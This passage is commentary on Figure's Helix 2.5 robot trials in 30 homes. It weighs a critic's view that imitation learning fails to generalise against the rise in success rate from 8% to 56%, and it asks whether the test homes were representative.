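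Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder and former chief executive of the motion control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates. But he argued that they prove imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying examples, does not generalise. By his standard, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

He is right about Helix 2.5 by that definition, but the definition combines two questions, whether learning carries over to new homes at all and whether it does so reliably. The rise from 8% to 56% shows that what the model learned from other people's homes did carry over, but the 183 failures show that it did not do so reliably. The real disagreement is about whether more examples can fix this or whether imitation has a limit well below what a household needs, which the test was not designed to settle.

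极客公园 suggests that GPT-6, OpenAI's general-purpose model, has raised expectations. When GPT-6 controls a robot, it can attempt a task it was not trained for, see what went wrong and change its approach. A model that learned by imitation may instead repeat the same movement in a situation its examples did not cover. Helix 2.5 has some ability to adjust. In one clip that 智东西 describes, the robot failed to grasp the last object on the floor, then tried again from a different angle.

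The 30 homes may have been less varied than one would expect. The 极客公园 reporter thought they still looked like well-lit show homes. Rented homes in one part of California are likely to be tidier and more alike than future customers' homes, so the success rate could be lower in a dark, crowded flat. Figure could check this by testing in occupied homes chosen by someone outside the company.
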